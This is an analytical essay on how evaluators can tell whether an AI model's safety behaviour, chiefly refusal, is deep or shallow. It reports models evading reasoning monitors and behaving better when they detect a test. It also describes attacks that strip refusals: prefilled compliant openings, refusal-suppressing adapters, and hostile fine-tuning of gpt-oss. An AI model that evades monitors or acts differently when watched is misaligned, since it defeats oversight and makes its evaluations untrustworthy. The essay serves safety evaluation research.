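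A developer's own comparison can also show mixed results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but that Astra models could evade monitors of their written reasoning. The evidence for evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

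### A trait carried over or a recipe repeated

Two versions of a model may behave alike because a disposition carried over, but only if the developer kept training the same weights. A model trained from scratch has none of the old weights, and may behave the same only because the company reused its safety data, graders and tests. Outsiders seldom know whether a new version was built from the old weights or trained from scratch.

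Ozer and colleagues make the same point about the idea of a criminal career, which they borrow to describe model families. They treat each version as a separate system, so a family is more like successive generations than one person growing older. A decline in rule-breaking across a family is therefore a difference between versions, not a change in any individual model.

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas includes two models that share much of their ancestry but not their safety training. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-7B by further training a Qwen base model, while Qwen-2.5-7B had Qwen's own post-training. On OR-Bench, which tests borderline and harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.71% of the harmful requests and Qwen-2.5-7B with 0.16%. This gap suggests that post-training affects safety behaviour more than ancestry does, and it fits the auditors' view that post-training matters more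 than architecture. But DeepSeek's model also learned to write out its reasoning, so safety training isn't the only difference.

A sharp change between versions is equally hard to interpret. If the refusal rate falls, the developer may have decided that the old model refused too much, so the drop doesn't show that the old model's refusals were fragile. Comparisons of versions are therefore better evidence about a company's habits than about the depth of any one model's safety. They are useful for forecasting as long as those habits continue.

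### What developers disclose about re-testing

Anyone relying on a published score needs to know whether the developer has tested the current version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. They call an update silent if it materially changes what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. Their definition covers new filters and new rules for routing requests as well as new weights.

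| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents substantial re-testing for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

The last row shows the most serious gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but the card doesn't match these names to the dated versions offered in the API. Anthropic came closest to filling this gap because it names the exact version it evaluated, but an outsider still has to trust that the API serves that version with the same system prompt and filters. No provider that runs a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. DeepSeek served ten documented releases under one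 name, "deepseek-chat", in 19 months.

These figures measure disclosure, so a provider that scores badly may still re-test carefully in private. One author did all the scoring, and the other checked the evidence. Testers can detect later changes, at least to the model itself, if each deployment is identified by a hash, a code computed from its contents, as the hosting company Replicate does. Outside testing also faces a legal obstacle, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

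Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large shift in capability or in refusals on a fixed set of tests should require a full new evaluation. Smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and changes to the system prompt or filter would have to be logged. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and any real threshold for drift would have to allow for how often an unchanged model responds differently to the same prompt.

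For now, much depends on developers' safety frameworks, which set out what they will test and when, but developers revise these too. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice has signatories send each update to the AI Office. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive frameworks. Developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a customer who relies on a developer's promise to re-test would be wise to compare the old and new texts.

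## What would count as evidence that a safety property is deep

Calling a safety property deep is a claim about a disposition, meaning how a model would behave in conditions nobody has tried yet. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when a failed test is evidence that something lacks a disposition.

### Packed glass and annealed glass

The natural definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis. As David Lewis states it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way when it met the stimulus. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. By the same rule, a model is disposed to refuse if it would refuse a harmful request, and a single clear failure would show that it lacks the disposition.

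Lewis and many other philosophers think this definition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass wrapped in packing material. It wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing is a mask, meaning it blocks the response without changing the glass. C. B. Martin's counterexample is a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the moment anything touches it. The wire's disposition to conduct is "finkish", meaning it vanishes when tested. Dispositions can also disappear in more ordinary ways. Lewis mentions glass-blowers, who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile.

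Lewis repairs the conditional analysis by requiring a disposition to have a causal basis, an intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to produce the response if the thing kept that property for long enough. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, notes that this deals with finks but not masks. A model's causal basis for refusing must lie somewhere in its weights, which helps to separate two kinds of failure.

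A misleading prompt can hide a model's disposition to refuse without removing it. If someone prefills the reply with "Sure, here are the steps", the model may comply, but its weights haven't changed, and it will refuse again once the prefill is gone. Retraining changes the weights that the disposition depends on. The prefill failure limits what we can say about the current model, which refuses unless someone else writes the first words of its reply. If a model fails only after retraining, that limits what we can say about modified copies and is poor evidence about the original.

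The distinction between masking a disposition and removing it isn't always sharp. A LoRA adapter that suppresses refusals leaves the original weights frozen, so detaching it brings the refusals back. Whether the adapter masked or removed the disposition depends on whether we count the adapter as part of the model.

Models that recognise a test are the closest analogue to a fink. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. But the model's weights stay the same during a test, so it doesn't lose a disposition the way Martin's wire does. More accurately, such a model has a narrow disposition to behave well when it detects a test, and this looks like a general disposition to the tester.

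Philosophers call this mimicking. A filter can also mimic a model's refusal. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Likewise, when a filter blocks a harmful request, the credit belongs to the filter, even though the user sees only a refusal.

Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Some philosophers say that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Others, including Manley and Wasserman, treat dispositions as a matter of degree, so that a thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. This view suits refusal, which evaluators already report as a rate. But it requires deciding which cases to include and how much weight to give each, a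 problem benchmark makers also face when they choose prompts. Evaluators don't have to settle the philosophical dispute to test a specific claim, such as that a model refuses harmful requests in any language, with unmodified weights and no prefilling.

### When a result is evidence

A test can only support a claim of depth if a deep property and a shallow one would tend to give different results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on this. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

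(1 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.10) = 1/9.

If the attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the multiplier is 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, so its failure is much weaker evidence. If it breaks 90% of both, the multiplier is 1 and its failure is no evidence. These rates are illustrative. Real ones are hard to find because almost no laboratory reports how often its attacks succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

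Running the same benchmark again provides little evidence about whether a safety property is deep, because a model with a durable disposition and one with a shallow trained response should get the same score. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data and then testing whether it still refuses is more informative, because refusal should survive better if it comes from a durable disposition.

### A test for each sense of "shallow"

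| Sense of "shallow" | Test | Result for depth | Result against depth | Likeliest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to the first words | Prefill compliant openings of many lengths | The model returns to refusing even after a long opening | It complies about as often as its base model would | Counting muddled replies as refusals |
| Limited to a small part of the network | Suppress small parts, and random parts of equal size | Refusal falls only when other abilities fall too | Suppressing one part removes refusal and little else | Concluding that the model refuses only a narrow range of requests |
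| Easy to remove | Fine-tune with several recipes and growing budgets | Removal costs at least as much as for other trained habits | A few examples remove refusal and spare other habits | Calling refusal durable because one recipe failed |
| Narrow | Try situations that safety training left out | The model refuses wherever it understands the request | It understands the request and complies | Blaming the disposition for a misunderstood request or a scoring error |

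A prefilling test should use longer openings than any the developer used in training. Otherwise, a model like the one Qi and colleagues trained on five-token openings would appear to have a deep safety property.

Reports that refusal is localized should be checked for how much of the model is involved. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal behaviour in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and in blocks in the middle of the network. MLP layers usually hold most of a model's weights, so this is far from tracing refusal to a single small component.

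The effort needed to remove a safeguard is the easiest of the four to misjudge. Papers on defences often report that a safeguard withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But according to research cited in *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. The number of steps is also a poor measure of effort. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

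Slow removal of a safety property can even be an artefact of how a network is parameterized. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) seemed to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced that resistance with little effort in the unfiltered model by changing its parameterization. Two networks can compute the same outputs from differently arranged weights, and the same training step can affect them very differently. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance. At the least, an evaluator should try several learning rates and parameterizations before attributing slow removal to a model's training.

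Testing whether a safety property is narrow requires situations that the developer didn't train on, and outsiders rarely know which those are. Kaur suggests reporting how consistently a model treats rewordings of the same request, and how much more often new families of attack succeed than known ones. A model that refuses last year's jailbreaks but not this year's has probably just learned to refuse those particular jailbreaks.

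### Agreement between different kinds of evidence

Evidence that a safety property is deep is stronger when methods with different weaknesses agree, because a single good result could come from a quirk of the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude from their crossed benchmarks that safety scores are "protocol-dependent measurements rather than intrinsic properties of a model". That fairly describes the scores they collected, but it doesn't rule out an intrinsic property that several protocols could detect together. They looked for such a property in their multitrait-multimethod analysis.

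The methods have to differ in more than their prompts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's safety depends on the outcomes of its actions, so its answers to questions about imagined situations can't establish that it is safe. An evaluator could combine chat requests graded by a judge, agent tasks checked by a program, and a probe of the activations. A judge that is too lenient would then distort only the chat results.

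Testing a model after weight changes of several known sizes shows how its safety declines as the changes grow, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show. Kaplan varies the share of harmful training answers, and Kaya scales rounding errors. A gradual fall in the refusal rate gives some warning, but if refusals collapse after the smallest change, the property is shallow by almost any standard. The evaluator also needs a null test and a control, such as the same amount of training on harmless data.

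Internal measurements can support behavioural ones. In Kaplan's experiments on Llama, the two changed together as the share of harmful training answers grew, and such different measurements would be unlikely to share the same error. In the Qwen model, they diverged until Kaplan turned the reasoning off. A mismatch like this doesn't show which measurement is right, but it gives the evaluator a reason to look for something masking the change.

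The most practical test of whether a safety property is deep is whether its score predicts the model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) reports that simulating a model's future use gave informative estimates of how often it would misbehave in production, and that these were better than estimates based on production conversations chosen for being adversarial. The model also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested about as often in the simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. The simulations could also start from public collections of chats, so outsiders could use the method.

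A forecast of a model's safety behavior is evidence of depth if it stays accurate after the requests, the tools or the users change. If next month's users ask much the same things as last month's, the forecast will be accurate even when training has taught the model only a narrow response.

### Fragile compared with what

Each test also needs a comparison with behaviours unrelated to safety. Suppose a model's refusal rate falls by ten points after fine-tuning. If the rate at which it answers in the requested format falls as much, fine-tuning has damaged what the model learned in post-training, and safety is not especially fragile. If its formatting and maths scores hold steady, refusal is unusually fragile. If none of these measures, including refusal, had fallen, the fine-tuning may have been too weak to test anything.

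Tests of whether a safety property is deep need to control for general ability, because a broken model can look either safe or unsafe. That control isn't enough, since a maths score draws on years of human text, while refusal comes mostly from a short period of post-training. The fairest comparison is with another behaviour from post-training that the model shows about as reliably as it refuses, and that depends on a similar choice early in the reply.

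Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *When Safety Becomes an Outlier*. They trained a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed unrelated sentence, or with a safe reply written for that request. Their results suggest that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any other stock sentence. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on harmful requests it hadn't trained on. The gradients for the two were also similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, compared with 7.3 for the tailored replies, though this measurement used only four prompts.

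This suggests that at least some of the fragility comes from the stock sentence rather than from safety itself. Zhang and colleagues propose training on tailored replies instead, and models trained that way were safer after further harmless fine-tuning. But much of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning, so it is less clear whether their safety lasted better. The fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's rate of harmful replies from 23.9% to 86.5% when the model had been trained on blunt refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% when it had been trained on tailored replies, about 60 points in both cases. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was slightly larger for tailored replies (30 points against 26). It was clearly smaller only in a third comparison (26 against 38).

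### Two models that both score 95%

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B each refuse 190 of 200 harmful requests. An evaluator reruns the test without changing anything, then translates the requests, fine-tunes each model on tax questions, and quantizes each to 4 bits. For comparison, the evaluator also uses 200 harmless prompts to test each model's habit of opening with a one-sentence summary when the system prompt asks for one.

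| Condition (invented figures) | A: refusals | A: comparison habit | B: refusals | B: comparison habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Unchanged, second run | 94.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Requests translated | 92.0% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuned on tax questions | 91.5% | 92.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 93.5% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 95.0% |

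Model A lost between 1.5 and 3.5 points under each of the three changes. With 200 prompts, and treating the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% margin on each loss is nearly 5 points, so chance could account for all three losses. But the changes may still have affected A. The loss after fine-tuning was 3.5 points, plus or minus 4.9, so the true loss could be as high as about 8 points. A much larger loss is unlikely under any of the changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points, the test would need about 1,050 prompts, or fewer if the evaluator compared the replies prompt by prompt.

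Model B's refusals fell by 24 points (±7) on translated requests and by 37 points (±7.5) after fine-tuning, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either drop. The 7-point drop after quantization is less certain. It exceeds its own margin of 5.4 points, but not the 7.3-point margin that a strict correction for six comparisons would require.

The comparison habit shows that fine-tuning specifically damaged B's refusal. B lost 37 points on refusal and 3 on the habit, a difference of 34 points, give or take about 9. A lost the same amount on both. If B's summaries had also fallen to around 60%, the right conclusion would have been that this fine-tune damages trained habits in general.

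B's two large losses support different claims. Translating the requests didn't change B's weights, so the loss after translation shows that B's refusals in the original language don't extend to the other languages, provided that B understood the translations and the judge could grade the replies. The loss after fine-tuning is a reason for a company not to trust B's published score for its own fine-tuned copy, but it is weak evidence about how the original model treats English speakers.

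A's record is decent evidence of durability under three ordinary changes, and a customer who plans one of them should prefer A. The table gives no reason to prefer either model for a customer who will run the original version in one language. Neither record shows what would happen if someone prefilled the model's replies, fine-tuned it to remove its refusals or gave it tools.

### If training can remove any behaviour

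Critics of removal tests point out that enough fine-tuning can erase anything a network does, including the ability to write grammatically, so removing a model's refusals proves nothing. They are right about unlimited fine-tuning, because an attack that succeeds against every model succeeds equally often whether safety is deep or shallow. By Kaur's arithmetic, its success is therefore not evidence for either.

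The amount of training needed to remove a property can still be informative. Fine-tuning on ten examples, costing 20 cents, would not erase a model's knowledge of French, so if it erases the model's refusals, the two differ in some real way. The relevant evidence would be a curve showing how much refusal, and how much of several other habits, remains after each amount of training.

Some of the difference may come from a general asymmetry in training. Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. In every model and dataset they tried, training a later copy back toward an earlier stage produced a lower loss than training the earlier copy forward. If going back is generally easier, then refusals that take less training to remove than to install are unremarkable, unless they also take less to remove than other behaviours that took as much training to install.

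### Testing gpt-oss without its refusals

A developer can also measure what a model can do without its refusals, on the assumption that someone will remove them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe the released version of a model, while a determined attacker would fine-tune it first. They played the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

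The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on tests of general ability held up. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and specialist data, and the cybersecurity training used 264 hacking challenges.

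One biology test shows how refusals had hidden what the model could do. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts on tests of debugging laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead, and it was generally the most capable of the open models compared. The training barely helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and every version scored at or below o3's level.

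OpenAI judged the added risk to be small, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. But Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is. They also used limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have made the model more dangerous than they did. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

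The study doesn't show whether gpt-oss's refusals were deep, and it was designed so that the answer wouldn't matter. This approach works only while the model without its refusals is weak enough to release. *TamperBench* notes that leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that open models are only several months behind. Once a model could do serious harm without its refusals, its developer would again need to know how hard they are to remove. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

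### If only the deployed product matters

The depth of a safety property matters less when the product is fixed. Customers use a particular model with particular filters and settings, so it is largely right for them to test that product and ignore what its model would do in some other form. This is also a good argument against choosing a model by its benchmark score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) agrees that tests of the model can't replace tests of the deployed system. It adds that companies' usual measurements, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, mostly show whether the product serves the company's goals, not whether it helps users check its answers, for example.

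Product tests also need more prompts as harms get rarer. Kaur calculates that if one reply in 100 is harmful, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it takes nearly 30,000 prompts, and for the rarest harms the number is impractical. The prompts also have to resemble real use. In Kaur's comparison, prompts within two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user queries, although real attacks might be closer to the benchmarks. So even someone who cares only about the product has to assume something about how the model's behaviour generalises to rare harms and unfamiliar requests.

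Operators also change their products. They may shorten the model's reasoning, add a tool or move to the provider's next version, and each change creates a configuration that nobody has tested. Good evidence that a safety property is deep would justify lighter testing after a small change. Without it, the operator has to test each new configuration as if it were a new product.
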